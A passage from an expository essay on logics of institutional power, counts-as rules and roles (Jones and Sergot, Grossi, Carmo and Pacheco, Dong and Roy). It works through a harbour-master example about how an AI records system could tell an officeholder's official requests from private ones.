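Ross's arithmetic depends on the principles for "and" and "or", at least if the consequences are institutional facts too. These principles combine the three ways of becoming harbour master into one condition and the eight consequences into one combined consequence. Later logicians have criticised little on the list except the last item.

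Jones and Sergot add to this an operator, Dc, for what holds according to institution c. Grossi and Jones read DcX as "it is a constraint of institution c that X", and a natural reading for facts about the port is "c recognises that X". The operator obeys the same two principles as obligation in standard deontic logic. If c recognises both "if A then B" and A, it recognises B, and c never recognises a contradiction. As with obligation, X does not follow from DcX.

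Two bridging principles connect the arrow with the operator:

- (X ⇒c Y) → Dc(X → Y). If X counts as Y in c, then it is a constraint of c that if X, then Y.
- (X ⇒c Y) → (X → DcX). If X counts as something in c, then whenever X is true, c recognises it.

Let n stand for "the closing notice is signed" and k for "the port is closed". Assume for now that only the harbour master can sign. The step from signature to closure then goes as follows.

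1. n ⇒c k. This is the rule in the Act.
2. n. Ana has signed.
3. Dcn. The town recognises that the notice is signed, by the second bridging principle.
4. Dc(n → k). The town recognises that if the notice is signed, the port is closed, by the first bridging principle.
5. Dck. The town recognises that the port is closed.

The conclusion is Dck and not k, which suits a port because the town can recognise the port as closed even while a yacht is sailing in. The signals should follow Dck. But the operator tracks what the rules make official, which can differ from what the files contain. If someone forges Ana's signature, step 2 is false and the derivation does not establish Dck, even if the AI system's records contain a convincing copy.

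If we drop the assumption that only the harbour master can sign, the derivation of Dck has a small gap. Let h be "Ana is harbour master" and write E(Ana, n), as before, for "Ana sees to it that the notice is signed". The full rule is (h ∧ E(Ana, n)) ⇒c k. The mayor's decree counts as making Ana harbour master, so we can derive Dch, that the town recognises her as harbour master. But recognition doesn't imply truth, so we can't derive h, and the second bridging principle works only when the whole antecedent is true. We also have no rule yet by which the town recognises that Ana signed. We can close the gap by adding a rule that certain marks on an official form count as Ana's signing a notice. The town then recognises both halves of the antecedent, and Dck follows. A programmer might well forget this rule because it seems too obvious to write down.

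Jones and Sergot developed this logic to define institutional power. An agent has the institutional power to bring about Y in c if some act by that agent counts in c as bringing about Y. Assuming Ana is harbour master, she has the power to close the port because E(Ana, n) ⇒c k. In their own wedding example, the result is itself an act, since an official's declaration counts as guaranteeing that the institution sees to it that the couple are married.

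The definition doesn't mention permission, so it keeps power and permission apart, as test 4 requires. In test 5 it has the same gap as Markovich's formula for disability. It doesn't imply that the town recognises a dismissal, but it also doesn't imply that the town still recognises the auditor as employed without the further assumption that institutional facts stay as they are unless some rule changes them.

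### A blackmailer and the harbour master's pen

In ordinary logic, if X implies Y, then X together with anything else still implies Y. Jones and Sergot deliberately leave this principle, called strengthening the antecedent, out of their list, along with some others. They justify leaving it out with the example of an official who has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual. If someone else influences the official to perform it, the couple are married, but that person has not acquired a power to marry people. "Institutional power is not transferable in that way," they write.

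Suppose a blackmailer, b, makes Ana sign a closing notice. If the logic allowed strengthening, the blackmailer would gain her power in four steps.

1. E(Ana, n) ⇒c k. Ana's signing counts as closing the port.
2. (E(Ana, n) ∧ E(b, E(Ana, n))) ⇒c k. By strengthening, so does Ana's signing together with the blackmailer's making her sign.
3. Nobody can make Ana sign unless she signs, so the longer antecedent is equivalent to E(b, E(Ana, n)) alone.
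4. E(b, E(Ana, n)) ⇒c k. By swapping equivalents, the blackmailer's making her sign counts as closing the port.

Under the definition of institutional power, the blackmailer now has the power to close the port. An AI system that identified its principals by asking who has that power would count the blackmailer as one. It would also have to count anyone else who talked Ana into signing, including itself if its advice persuaded her.

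Leaving out strengthening keeps the blackmailer off the list, but the port is still closed. Ana did sign, so the five-step derivation works as before and the town recognises the closure. The threat makes no difference because the bridging principles turn the counts-as rule into an ordinary conditional, which does allow strengthening. Many legal systems would treat a notice extorted by threats as void or open to challenge. To get that result, the drafters could add "freely" to the rule, or the logic could let exceptions defeat rules. Grossi and Jones illustrate a version of the second approach with a couple who threaten to kill the officer marrying them.

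Jones and Sergot also reject the inference from "X counts as Y" to "X counts as Y or Z". In ordinary logic, "Y" implies "Y or Z" for any Z. If "counts as" allowed the same step, the words "I pronounce you man and wife" would count as guaranteeing that either the couple are married or Nixon is impeached. Sileno and colleagues quote this example and Jones and Sergot's verdict that the conclusion would be "bizarre".

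Some later systems do allow strengthening. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre represent a rule as an input-output pair, and one of their principles lets the user add anything to the input. They compute results in two stages, which Grossi and Jones write roughly as out(REG, out(CONS, A)). The constitutive rules CONS turn the brute facts A into institutional facts, and the regulative rules REG turn those into duties and permissions. This design is sensible if the question is only whether ships must now stay out, and the blackmailer's involvement changes nothing unless the law makes an exception for it. The design causes problems if someone reads the pairs as a register of who has which powers.

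### Four things "counts as" could mean

Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum instead define "counts as" in terms of simpler notions, starting from the idea that such statements classify things. For example, saying that bicycles count as vehicles under a park's rules classifies bicycles as vehicles. Their *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules* (2007) and its journal version, *The many faces of counts-as* (2008), distinguish three readings of "counts as". The 2013 chapter by Grossi and Jones gives four.

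In the formulas, a context c is a set of possible situations. [c]X means that X holds in every situation in c, [−c]X means that X holds in every situation outside c, and [U]X means that X holds in every possible situation.

- **Classificatory:** [c](X → Y). In context c, every case of X is a case of Y.
- **Proper classificatory:** [c](X → Y) ∧ ¬[U](X → Y). Every case of X is a case of Y in c, but this is not so everywhere.
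- **Ascriptive:** [c](X → Y) ∧ ¬[c]Δ(X → Y). The symbol Δ tells the logic to forget the vocabulary of Y. The classification holds in c, but it would fail if people forgot what the context means by Y, so Y is a newly introduced concept.
- **Constitutive:** [c]Φ ∧ [−c]¬Φ, where X → Y is one of the rules in Φ. Here Φ is the institution's whole set of rules, joined by "and". All the rules hold in every situation in c, and at least one fails in every situation outside it, so the rules define the context. Grossi and Jones's description also requires that X → Y does not hold everywhere, which adds ¬[U](X → Y).

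The ascriptive and constitutive readings each imply the proper classificatory reading, which implies the plain classificatory one. It is less clear whether the constitutive reading also implies the ascriptive one, because it is the stronger of the two in one of the chapter's formulas but the two are independent in a later diagram.

A ban on vehicles in parks shows why the distinctions are useful. In Grossi's version, which Sileno and colleagues report, the park's rules state that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles, which is constitutive. Bicycles are such conveyances everywhere, which is plain classification. It follows that bicycles count as vehicles under the park's rules. This is a proper classification because it is true there and false in some other places, but the rules do not state it.

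"Ana's signature closes the port" has the same status as the statement about bicycles. It follows from the Act's rule that the harbour master's signed notice closes the port, together with the fact that Ana is the harbour master. It is true all morning on 1 June, while she holds the office. An AI system that stored it as a rule would still have it in the afternoon, when it is no longer true.

Whenever the Act's rules hold and a blackmailer makes the harbour master sign a closing notice, the port is closed, so extorting the signature counts as closing the port on the classificatory reading. It also counts on the proper reading, because an extorted signature closes nothing in places without such an Act, and on the ascriptive reading, because the implication depends on what "closed" means in the Act. Only the constitutive reading excludes this, because the Act contains no rule about extorted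 signatures. Anyone who wants to define institutional power with these tools therefore needs the constitutive reading, and has to consult the text of the rules as well as what follows from them.

### Recognised as closed, or simply closed?

The two approaches also draw different conclusions from the same event. For Jones and Sergot, the rule and Ana's signature always yield Dck, which means that the town recognises the port as closed. For Grossi and his co-authors, they yield k, which means that the port is closed, but only if we also assume that the situation belongs to the context that the rules define.

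Suppose the port holds an emergency drill in which Ana signs a closing notice on the usual form. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the town recognises the port as closed unless the drafters remembered to exclude drills from the antecedent. In the other logic, someone must first decide whether the drill lies inside the Act's context. That seems the natural question, but the logic provides no way to answer it.

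Jones and Sergot's operator fits better when an AI system deals with several institutions. Suppose a national coastguard treats a port as closed only when the closure appears in its own register, and the closure has not yet been entered there. The town recognises the port as closed, while the coastguard recognises it as open. With one operator for each institution, both statements can be true. In the other logic, no situation can satisfy both sets of rules unless the logician splits "closed" into two terms. A system that answers to the harbour master has reason to track whose rules it is applying, which the operator's subscript records.

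A variant by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues replaces contexts with what groups of an institution's members accept, so a rule is in force only if the members accept it.

### Can counts-as rules be chained?

Institutional facts build on one another. Yamada (2019), in *Count-as Conditionals in Channel Theory*, quotes an example from Searle's later work: making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering a certain sentence counts as entering into a contract, and entering into a certain contract counts as getting married. It seems obvious that making the noises counts as getting married, and this follows from Jones and Sergot's principle of transitivity. They accepted the principle based on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on how people perform one act by performing another.

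Transitivity fails on the proper classificatory reading. Suppose that under the Port Act tugs count as pilot craft and pilot craft count as boats. Neither is true everywhere, since not all ports use tugs to carry pilots and some pilots arrive by helicopter. It follows that tugs are boats under the Act. But tugs are boats everywhere, so this classification does not depend on the Act and is not a proper one. A weaker principle does hold: if X counts as Y, and X and Y together count as Z, then X counts as Z. It cannot be used to link the two rules about tugs, because a tug that is also a pilot craft is a boat everywhere, so the second condition is not met.

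This failure is rather technical, since every link in the chain still holds in the context. Yamada's worry matters more in practice. The principle uses a single fixed c, which is reasonable if c is an institution, but in Searle's examples each level can have its own condition. Speaking the words of the wedding service counts as getting married when done before a presiding official, but not when done while making love. Whenever someone gets married, the conditions for all the levels are satisfied at once, so it is easy to overlook that the conditions differ.

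At the port, Ana's marks on paper count as a signature wherever people sign things. Her signature on the proper form counts as issuing a notice if she uses the port's official procedure. Issuing a notice counts as closing the port only if the person who issues it is harbour master. At 11 am on 1 June, all three conditions hold. At 1 pm, in test 2, only the first two hold, so the notice still looks valid. If a programmer had used transitivity to shorten the chain to "Ana's signed form closes the port", it would omit the third step, which is the only one that fails.

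Yamada models such cases with Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's theory of information, which separates particular contexts from types of context. In their flashlight example, people rely on the rule that if the switch is on, the bulb is lit, and they do not mention the battery. Once someone asks whether the battery is dead, the rule needs another condition. The bulb may also be missing, which requires a further condition. "Ana's signature closes the port" is the same kind of rule, and it works as long as nobody has reason to ask whether she is still harbour master. An AI system can't wait for somebody to ask, so it needs to know at least some of the background conditions in advance and check them.

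### The hand goes down but the bid stays

Sileno and colleagues object that no logical conditional fully captures constitution. At an auction, raising a hand counts as making a bid, and the bid remains after the bidder lowers the hand. Under a conditional from "the hand is up" to "there is a bid", the bid would end when the hand came down. They accept conditionals for static classifications, such as bicycles counting as vehicles, where the institutional status lasts as long as the thing has the features that qualify it. For events, they think a formalism has to represent change directly.

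In Test 1, Ben takes over after Ana issues an open-ended closing notice. If the rule is that the port is closed while the harbour master is signing a closing notice, it reopens as soon as Ana finishes signing. If the rule is instead that the port is closed if a harbour master has signed a closing notice, that condition stays true for ever once she has signed. If a similar rule covers reopening, then as soon as Ben signs a reopening notice the town has to recognise the port as both closed and open, which Jones and Sergot's operator forbids. The drafter can add "and no harbour master has reopened it since", but every further way of ending a closure will need its own clause.

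Sileno and colleagues use Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling processes. A net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put them in others. Suppose a token is in the place "port open". When Ana signs a closing notice as harbour master, a transition removes that token and puts one in "port closed", where it stays until another transition moves it. Ben's appointment as harbour master moves a token in the part of the net that records who holds the office, but doesn't move the one in "port closed". So Ana's notice remains in force under Ben until he reopens the port. The drafters of an Act could make notices lapse when their signatory leaves, but they would have to add a transition for that, and here they have not.

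When a lasting state on one side corresponds to a lasting state on the other, the net needs extra structure to keep them synchronized, and Sileno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less efficient than a conditional. Their notation therefore uses logical rules for classifications and transitions for events.

They also suggest calling the relation between brute and institutional facts "supervenience". Philosophers use this term when one level can't change without some change at another. For example, a painting can't become more beautiful unless some patch of colour or something about the viewer changes. Likewise, the port's legal status can't change unless something happens outside the law. An AI system can use this to check its records. If they show that the port reopened overnight and that nobody signed, said or did anything and no deadline passed, the records are wrong.

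Supervenience is a thin account of constitution, though. It guarantees that some brute fact changed but doesn't identify which brute facts matter, and counts-as rules are meant to identify them. Sileno and colleagues offer supervenience as an initial direction and acknowledge the difficulty that people can change the rules connecting the two levels, whereas nobody can change how colours make up a painting. Grossi and Jones list the connection between counts-as and logics of action among the main open problems. Andreas Herzig, Lorini and Nicolas Troquard try to make this connection by putting counts-as statements inside a logic of agency, so that one act can generate another.

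A table in the paper by Sileno and colleagues is more immediately useful. It sorts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's examples of how laws specify a power, and its headings of qualification, performance and subject matter closely match the conditions that Bulygin counted as part of competence. For a judge, the law sets out how someone gets and keeps the post, what procedure the court must follow, and what falls within its jurisdiction. At the port, Ana's afternoon notice in test 2 fails on qualification, and her letter to the auditor in test 5 fails on subject matter.

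Her request in test 3 for a rival's records meets all three conditions. She is the harbour master, she makes the request through the proper login, and consulting records is part of the job. Under a counts-as rule built from these conditions, the request would count as an instruction from the office, even though she wants the records for herself.

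## How can a logic tell an officeholder's official acts from private ones?

Ana's request for a rival's records meets Hart's conditions for using a power because those conditions don't include the capacity in which she asks. Ana might order fuel for the harbour launch and then for her own boat, from the same supplier and in the same words, and the port should pay only for the first order. To record the difference, a logic has to describe acts and attach a role to each one.

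### Bringing things about

The operator E(a, F), for "a sees to it that F" or "a brings it about that F", comes from the work of Kanger, Lindahl and the philosopher Ingmar Pörn. It names an agent and a result but leaves out the method, so E(Ana, port closed) is true whether she signs on paper or on a screen. Almost every version of the operator obeys four principles, which Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, sets out:

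- E(a, F) → F. If Ana brings it about that the port is closed, the port is closed.
- (E(a, F) ∧ E(a, G)) → E(a, F ∧ G). If she brings about two things, she brings about both together.
- If F and G are logically equivalent, so are E(a, F) and E(a, G).
- ¬E(a, ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth. Nobody brings about what would have been so anyway.

People do not bring about everything that follows from what they bring about. Logical truths follow from everything, so if they did, Ana would bring it about, by closing the port, that every ship is either in the harbour or not, which the fourth principle rules out. Pörn's account of the operator is similar. E(a, F) is true if something a does makes F necessary, and F might have been false but for a's action.

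One operator can be nested inside another. E(Ana, E(b, F)) means that Ana gets b to bring about F, as a harbour master often does. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's first theory of "seeing to it that" implied that no one can get someone else to bring anything about, which Carmo counts as a drawback.

Combining the operator with permission and obligation can separate rules that sound alike. Carmo's example is a hospital regulation that patients have no right to see their own medical records. It could mean that doctors may read the records and patients may not, or that doctors have a duty to see to it that patients don't read them. An AI system that keeps a port's records has to distinguish these two kinds of rule, because only the second imposes a duty on the record keeper.

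### How Ana's duty becomes the skipper's

The operator causes trouble when combined with standard deontic logic. Suppose the mayor wants a berth for a visiting minister and orders Ana to get the yacht in that berth to move. The skipper has paid until Sunday and has no duty to leave, so Ana may have to offer a refund. Let a be Ana, b the skipper and F "the yacht moves".

1. E(a, E(b, F)) → E(b, F). If Ana gets the skipper to move the yacht, the skipper moves it. This is the first principle.
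2. In standard deontic logic, if X → Y is a logical truth, then so is OX → OY. If X holds in every acceptable world, Y does too.
3. O E(a, E(b, F)) → O E(b, F). If Ana ought to get the skipper to move the yacht, the skipper ought to move it.

Carmo calls this the transmission of obligations and finds it "clearly unacceptable". An AI system that reasoned this way could report the skipper for breaking a duty that only Ana had.

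The same rule also makes conflicts between people's duties impossible, although real officials do receive conflicting orders. If Ana keeps the channel open, then nobody else brings it about that the channel is blocked. So if she has a duty to keep it open, a naval officer has a duty not to block it and can't have orders to block it.

Carmo's remedy is to drop step 2 and use a weaker logic of obligation. But step 2 also supports good inferences. For example, if Ana ought to close the port and warn the coastguard, she presumably ought to warn the coastguard. Carmo allows for weaker versions of the rule that would keep some inferences like this one, but someone has to choose which versions to adopt.

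### An organisation made of roles

Carmo developed his account of organisations with Olga Pacheco, whose doctoral thesis he supervised. Pacheco (2001), in *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes*, starts from the legal idea of an artificial person. A company or an association makes contracts, has duties and answers for breaking them, and remains the same body when its members change. It is therefore an agent, but it cannot act directly, so someone has to act on its behalf. Carmo (2006), in *Roles, Counts-as and Deontic and Action Logics*, adds that outsiders must know this.

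Treating an organisation as a set of people leaves its duties with no clear owner, though it would be simpler. If a football team has to score five goals, it doesn't follow that each player has to score five. Saying that some member or other has the duty doesn't help either, because nobody could tell whom to blame for a defeat. Carmo thinks an organisation's rules must therefore assign its duties to someone, and must assign them by post rather than by name if the organisation is to outlast its staff.

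Suppose the Port Act also sets up a port authority, and harbour master is one of the posts in it. Write hm for that post and holds(a, hm) for "a is harbour master". A first attempt at a rule would be:

(holds(a, hm) ∧ E(a, F)) → E(authority, F)

On this rule, whatever the harbour master does, the authority does. If Ana buys a Fiat, the authority has bought a Fiat. Pacheco concludes that holding a role is not the same as acting in it, and adds the role to the operator. E(a:r, F) means that a brings it about that F while acting as holder of role r. Three principles govern it:

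- E(a:r, F) → E(a, F). What Ana does as harbour master, she does.
- E(a:r, F) → holds(a, r). Only a holder of the role can act in it.
- E(a:r, F) → E(o:itself, F), if r is a representative role of organisation o and F lies within its scope. What Ana does as harbour master, within the powers of the post, the authority does.

Carmo also gives a version of the third principle that replaces the arrow with "counts as", so that a legal system has to recognise the representation. The label "itself" marks what agents do on their own account. Ana buys her Fiat as "itself", so the third principle doesn't apply and the authority owes nothing.

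Anyone can act as "itself", but Pacheco finds no general relation between what people may do in that capacity and what they may do in their other roles. For example, a manager may be allowed to drive the company car to a meeting but not on holiday, and to express political opinions at home but not on the company's behalf. In some work on computer access control, if a user doesn't specify a role, the system treats the request as made in any role the user is qualified to play. Pacheco mentions this more generous rule but doesn't adopt it. Under it, almost all of Ana's private requests would count as official.

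### Test 1: the notice outlives the harbour master

In the Petri net, Ana's open-ended closure of the port stayed in force after Ben took over. The role operator gives a reason for this by treating the closure as an official act rather than a personal one. Let k again stand for "the port is closed".

1. E(Ana:hm, k). Ana closes the port as harbour master.
2. E(Ana:hm, k) → E(authority:itself, k). The post represents the authority in closing the port.
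3. E(authority:itself, k). The authority has closed the port.

The last line no longer contains Ana's name. The notice belongs to the authority, so it remains in force after Ben replaces her. Ben can reopen the port because the power to do that belongs to the post he now holds. If Ana had promised over dinner to let a friend moor free for life, she would have made that promise as "itself", and it would bind neither the authority nor Ben.

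Duties pass to Ben in a similar way. Carmo and Pacheco define a duty on a role as a duty on whoever holds it:

O_r F means that, for every a, holds(a, r) → O E(a:r, F).

Permissions and prohibitions have parallel definitions. At noon on 1 June, the formula stops applying to Ana and starts applying to Ben without anyone having to edit it. The formula also requires the holder to act in the role. If the harbour master has to publish tide tables, Ana doesn't fulfil that duty by posting them on her personal blog.

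An organisation's own duties pass to its staff through rules of the form O E(o:itself, F) → O_r F. Suppose that in April Ana, as harbour master, signs a contract to have the ferry berth dredged by August. Her signing obliges the authority to have this done. If the authority's statute gives such duties to the harbour master, Ben has to get the berth dredged, though he may never have heard of the contract. Carmo describes this as a circulation in which duties pass from the organisation to the holders of posts, whose acts create new duties for the organisation. Pacheco wrote specifications in this style for four real organisations, including the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence and an engineering school.

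The derivation still leaves out time. Line 3 holds when Ana acts, but the operator cannot carry the closure forward into June. Carmo acknowledges that the framework is mainly for static situations and suggests combining it with a logic of change.

*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, presents a separately developed logic of this kind. In it, agents can change physical facts directly, but they can change institutional facts, such as who is harbour master, only through counts-as rules attached to roles. After an act, an institutional fact holds if the act made it true under one of these rules, or if it held before and the act didn't make it false. When the mayor signs the decree of 1 June, rules attached to the role of mayor make "Ana is harbour master" false and "Ben is harbour master" true. No rule links the decree to reopening the port, so the port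 stays closed.

### Does an assistant work for Ana or for the harbour master?

Roles can also form chains. Pacheco distinguishes acting as j's representative from acting as j's representative when j is acting as administrator of company k. The second case requires checking that the person represents j and that j is an administrator of k. If both are true, the act counts as j's act as administrator, and therefore as the company's own act.

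This gives a precise way to distinguish an AI system that represents Ana from one that represents her only when she acts as harbour master. The two would be hard to tell apart in May. On 1 June, the first can go on booking her holidays, but the second has nothing left to do because Ana can't act in a role she no longer holds. Neither would take instructions from Ben. To do that, a system would need an appointment that refers to the post, so that it represents whoever is acting as harbour master.

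Lawyers and logicians also separate representation from mandate. Representation is a power to act in someone else's name, so that the effects fall on them. Mandate is a duty to do what someone has asked. In Pacheco's version of a mandate contract, the person who accepts the task has to carry it out in that role, and the person who gave it has to make sure the means are available. Either can exist without the other. Ana might ask the AI system to find a fuel supplier and negotiate a price, but sign the contract herself. The system would then have a mandate without the power to bind the authority. She might instead let it sign for deliveries without asking it to accept any particular one.

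In *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo treat representation as a case of "counts as". A contract that j makes in k's name has the same effects as one that k makes. To allow for this, their reading of "A counts as B" has two parts. First, if A happens, the institution normally recognises B. This covers physical acts, such as tearing up a receipt to free a debtor. Second, if the institution recognises A, it normally recognises B. This covers acts that are already institutional, such as j's contract.

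The word "normally" allows for exceptions. Raising a hand at an auction normally counts as a bid, but perhaps not if the bidder is scratching his head. Likewise, Ana's fuel order could normally bind the authority unless it exceeds her spending limit. However, the computational system that Governatori and Rotolo build on these ideas covers only one agent, so it can't yet represent how a contract Ana makes comes to bind the authority.

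### Acting in all one's roles at once

Herzig and colleagues' logic has a weakness that matters for test 3. Its counts-as rules mention roles and informally concern what someone does "while playing" a role, but when the logic computes an act's effects, it applies the rules for every role the agent holds. Suppose Ana is also secretary of the rowing club and signs a notice reading "No boats on Sunday". If the harbour master's signature closes the port and the secretary's cancels the club race, then under the logic she has done both, even if she was thinking only of the race.

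A modeller could describe the acts in more detail, treating signing on the authority's paper and signing on the club's paper as different physical acts with different rules. The port would then stay open. This works whenever the two capacities leave different traces, but Ana's private request for records leaves the same trace as an official one, so a more detailed description cannot distinguish them.

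Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, criticize earlier models for describing roles mostly by rights and permissions and neglecting powers. They distinguish three kinds of power, using a department director as their example. The director can commit the department to pay by signing a purchase order, change the director's own role by taking on new responsibilities, and put employees under a duty by giving commands.

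Boella and van der Torre also disagree with Carmo and Pacheco about whether a role is an agent. Carmo and Pacheco say it is not. If several people hold the role "administrator", Pacheco asks, would the role's doing something mean that one of them did it or that they all did it together? Boella and van der Torre treat a role as an agent with its own beliefs and goals, which its holder is expected to act on. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because they call this a metaphor and in their model a role acts only through its holder.

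The metaphor's one advantage is that it gives a role a state that changes over time and passes to the next holder. Ben inherits the post of harbour master as Ana left it, including the commitments she added. But a system that took the metaphor too literally might act on what "the harbour master" would want when nobody in the post had asked for anything. The formal examples don't solve test 3 either, because their rules respond to an action by the person who holds the role without recording whether that person was acting in it.

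Agent programming approaches roles from the holder's side. Boella and van der Torre describe models in which a software agent can take up and abandon roles as it runs. The agent takes up a role by adopting its goals, and the system may restrict the order, so that only a student can become a teaching assistant. In object-oriented programming, an object with several roles can respond according to the role in which another part of the program calls on it. For example, an object asked for its address as an employee gives the office address, not the private one. This would help an AI system that was itself deputy harbour master, but the sender's role matters more for a system that receives instructions.

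### Test 3: what makes a request official?

Test 3 can be answered once the role is written into the operator. Ana asks for the rival's records in the role "itself", not as harbour master. The principle that turns a harbour master's acts into the authority's acts therefore doesn't apply, and her request is not an instruction from the office. Her permission to read the records covers only what she does as harbour master, so the AI system should refuse.

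That answer assumes that someone already knows the capacity in which she asked. Pacheco thinks an act's legal effects depend on whether the institution recognises it as official, which may differ from whether it was official. Sometimes the institution appoints people to recognise acts on its behalf. When a notary draws up a deed in which i sells a house for j, the notary's act counts as recognition that i acted for j, even if the notary is mistaken.

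In other cases, the context determines whether an act is official. A priest who celebrates a religious ceremony is acting as a priest, and a lawyer in chambers is acting as a lawyer. A police officer in uniform is usually acting officially, though Pacheco notes that an officer who hands in a personal tax return in uniform is still acting privately.

Carmo turns such cues into rules about when an act counts as an act in a role. These rules give different results for Ana's private request and for her closing notice in test 4, which closed the port even though the mayor had forbidden the notice.

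| An act by the holder counts as official if … | Private request for records | Forbidden closing notice |
|---|---|---|
| it is a typical act of the role, as when a notary signs a deed | Official, which is wrong | Official, which is right |
| the holder does it in the organisation's building | Official if she asks from her office, which is wrong | Official only if she signs it there |
| the holder could do it in that role | Official, which is wrong | Official, which is right |
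| the role also permits it | Depends on how the permission is worded | Not official, which is wrong |
| the holder first shows the required document | Official only if she has the document | Official if she has the document |

The fourth rule looks promising for test 3 but would give the wrong result in test 4. In test 3, if harbour masters may read records only for port business, the role doesn't permit reading them for private use, so the request doesn't count as official. In test 4, the mayor has forbidden the closure, so Ana's notice would not be an act of the harbour master, and the port would be open. Applying the rule to every act would make power depend on permission again.

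So a port needs different rules for different acts, because people outside the authority rely on some of them and not others. Captains rely on closing notices and can't see the motives behind them. If Ana closes the port to help a friend's ferry business, captains should be able to treat the notice as official and leave her motives to the mayor or a court. Her request for records goes to the authority's own system, and nobody outside the authority relies on it, so the system can ask what the records are for.

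### Evidence that an AI system would need

Pacheco's last chapters deal with a gatekeeper, g, that controls a service someone wants, such as reading a document. This is close to the position of the port's AI system. Write B(g, X) for "g believes that X" and H(a:r, F) for "a, acting in role r, attempts to bring it about that F", which can be true even if the attempt fails. With the notation simplified, the rule she arrives at is:

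(B(g, H(a:r, F)) ∧ B(g, holds(a, r)) ∧ P_r F) ⇒ O E(g, F)

If the gatekeeper believes that a holds role r and is asking in that role, and the role carries permission for F, this counts as putting the gatekeeper under a duty to provide F. Pacheco assumes that the gatekeeper knows each role's permissions, so the uncertainty is about whether a holds the role and is asking in it.

Someone can exploit either belief by convincing the gatekeeper that they hold a role when they don't, or that an agent is asking in a role when that agent isn't. An outsider who sends a message in Ana's name commits the second fraud, and so does Ana if she passes off her private curiosity as port business. Checking her identity, her appointment and the scope of her post would not expose Ana's fraud, since all three are in order.

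Under the formula, an AI system that believes Ana's story has a duty to hand over the records and does nothing wrong by complying, even if the story is false. The formula doesn't require the belief to be reasonable, so a gullible system would acquire a new duty each time someone told it a plausible lie. Pacheco holds that software can't itself break a legal norm and that what it does is always the responsibility of a person or an organisation, whether the user who misused it, the body it acts for, or the developer who left a bug in it. O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose giving AI agents legal duties. On either view, a designer has to add a standard for how much evidence the system needs before it believes a request is official.

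The system can get the person's identity from a login, her appointment from a register of decrees and her powers from the Port Act. Evidence of whether she is acting officially or privately is harder to get. The system could check whether the authority has any open business with the rival, or whether Ana wants the file sent to a private address. It could also ask which piece of port business the request concerns. If she says it is for herself, the system can treat the request as private. If she invents a reason, the system may still hand over the records, but it will have her statement on file for an auditor to check. Asking this for every routine lookup, such as a tide table, would be tiresome, so the question makes most sense for records that could be valuable to the person asking.

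None of these logics supplies such evidence. They take as a premise that an act was done in a role, or that a gatekeeper believes it was, and derive what follows. *Normative Positions* lists power, time and a richer set of action concepts as additions the Kanger-Lindahl tradition still needs, but even in a logic with all three, someone would have to supply Ana's reason for wanting the file as an input.

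Carmo's rule about showing a document is the closest to a practical answer, because it requires the person asking to show the role in which they are acting. In his example, someone who shows proof of owning a building and then signs a contract of sale is recognised as acting as its owner. The port could likewise decide that a request for commercial records counts as official only if the harbour master first cites a case number. Ana could still cite a false one, but she could no longer get the records just by being logged in. Someone would need the power to adopt that rule, and no act in Herzig and colleagues' logic could do so, because its counts-as rules never change.

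## How can a logic represent powers that change the rules themselves?

When someone adopts a rule that harbour masters must cite a case number before they read commercial records, the same request has a different legal effect from then on. Appointments, removals and amendments also change the legal effect of later acts. Standard deontic logic has no formula for what these acts do, as with the effect of Ana's closing notice.

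Logics of time and of computer programs come closer, but Sichelman notes that they generally describe what holds before and after an event without modelling how the event changes a rule. He mentions earlier work by Huimin Dong and Olivier Roy as an attempt to model that change.

They use an update operator. The formula [a]X means "if someone can perform act a, X holds afterwards", and ⟨a⟩X means "someone can perform a, and X holds afterwards". To evaluate either formula, one applies the act's changes to the current model and checks whether X holds in the result. Announcement, which Markovich borrowed, is a simple update of this kind that only deletes situations.

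### Closing a port by re-ranking situations

Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, adapt a more flexible update from the logic of knowledge and belief. They rank situations instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, with a separate ranking for each pair of parties. For example, one ranking could compare situations by how well a captain meets the duties that captains owe the port authority. In a finite model, the captain has a duty that p if p holds in every top-ranked situation that can be reached from the actual one by moving only up the ranking.

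Suppose a ship can either stay out of the harbour or enter it. If the two situations rank equally, the captain has no duty to do either.

A second model represents Ana's power to close the port. It contains elementary acts, each with a precondition and with effects on legal facts, and these acts have a ranking of their own. Closing the port takes two of them:

- Act c1 applies where Ana is harbour master and the ship stays out.
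- Act c2 applies where Ana is harbour master and the ship enters. It ranks below c1.

The update combines the two models in three steps.

1. Pair each situation with each act whose precondition it meets. Drop any situation that meets none.
2. Rank the pairs by their acts. Use the old ranking of situations only when the acts rank level.
3. Change the legal facts that the acts specify, and leave the agents' physical abilities alone.

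Dong and Roy call this a lexicographic update, because a dictionary also orders words by their first letters and uses the second letters only to break ties. After Ana's notice, the situation in which the ship stays out ranks above the other, so the captain has a duty to stay out. If Ana signs at 1 pm on 1 June, she is no longer harbour master, so neither act applies and the update cannot take place.

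In Dong and Roy's example, Ivy parks without a permit. She owes the city a fine only after John, a parking officer, confirms the violation, and his superior Mary can cancel his decision. An announcement permanently deletes situations, so it could not model Mary's power. Closing a port must also be reversible, or the port could never reopen.

Under Dong and Roy's update rule, Mary cancels the fine but does not fully restore the original model, although they write that she does. John's act removes the comparisons between Ivy's situation and the others, and Mary's cancellation does not bring them back because her two elementary acts, as Dong and Roy define them, have no ranking between them. Ranking one above the other would fix this.

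Reopening the port is harder to model. Ana's closure ranked one situation above another that had been level with it, and no later update can make them level again, because the old ranking still applies whenever an update leaves them tied. Dropping the comparison doesn't help, because if a situation is comparable only with itself, everything true in it becomes obligatory, a defect that Dong and Roy acknowledge. A captain waiting outside the reopened port would then have a duty to keep waiting. A modeller can avoid this by including spare copies of both situations. The closure leaves the copies level with each other, and the reopening moves them to the top of the ranking.

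### A power has to make a difference

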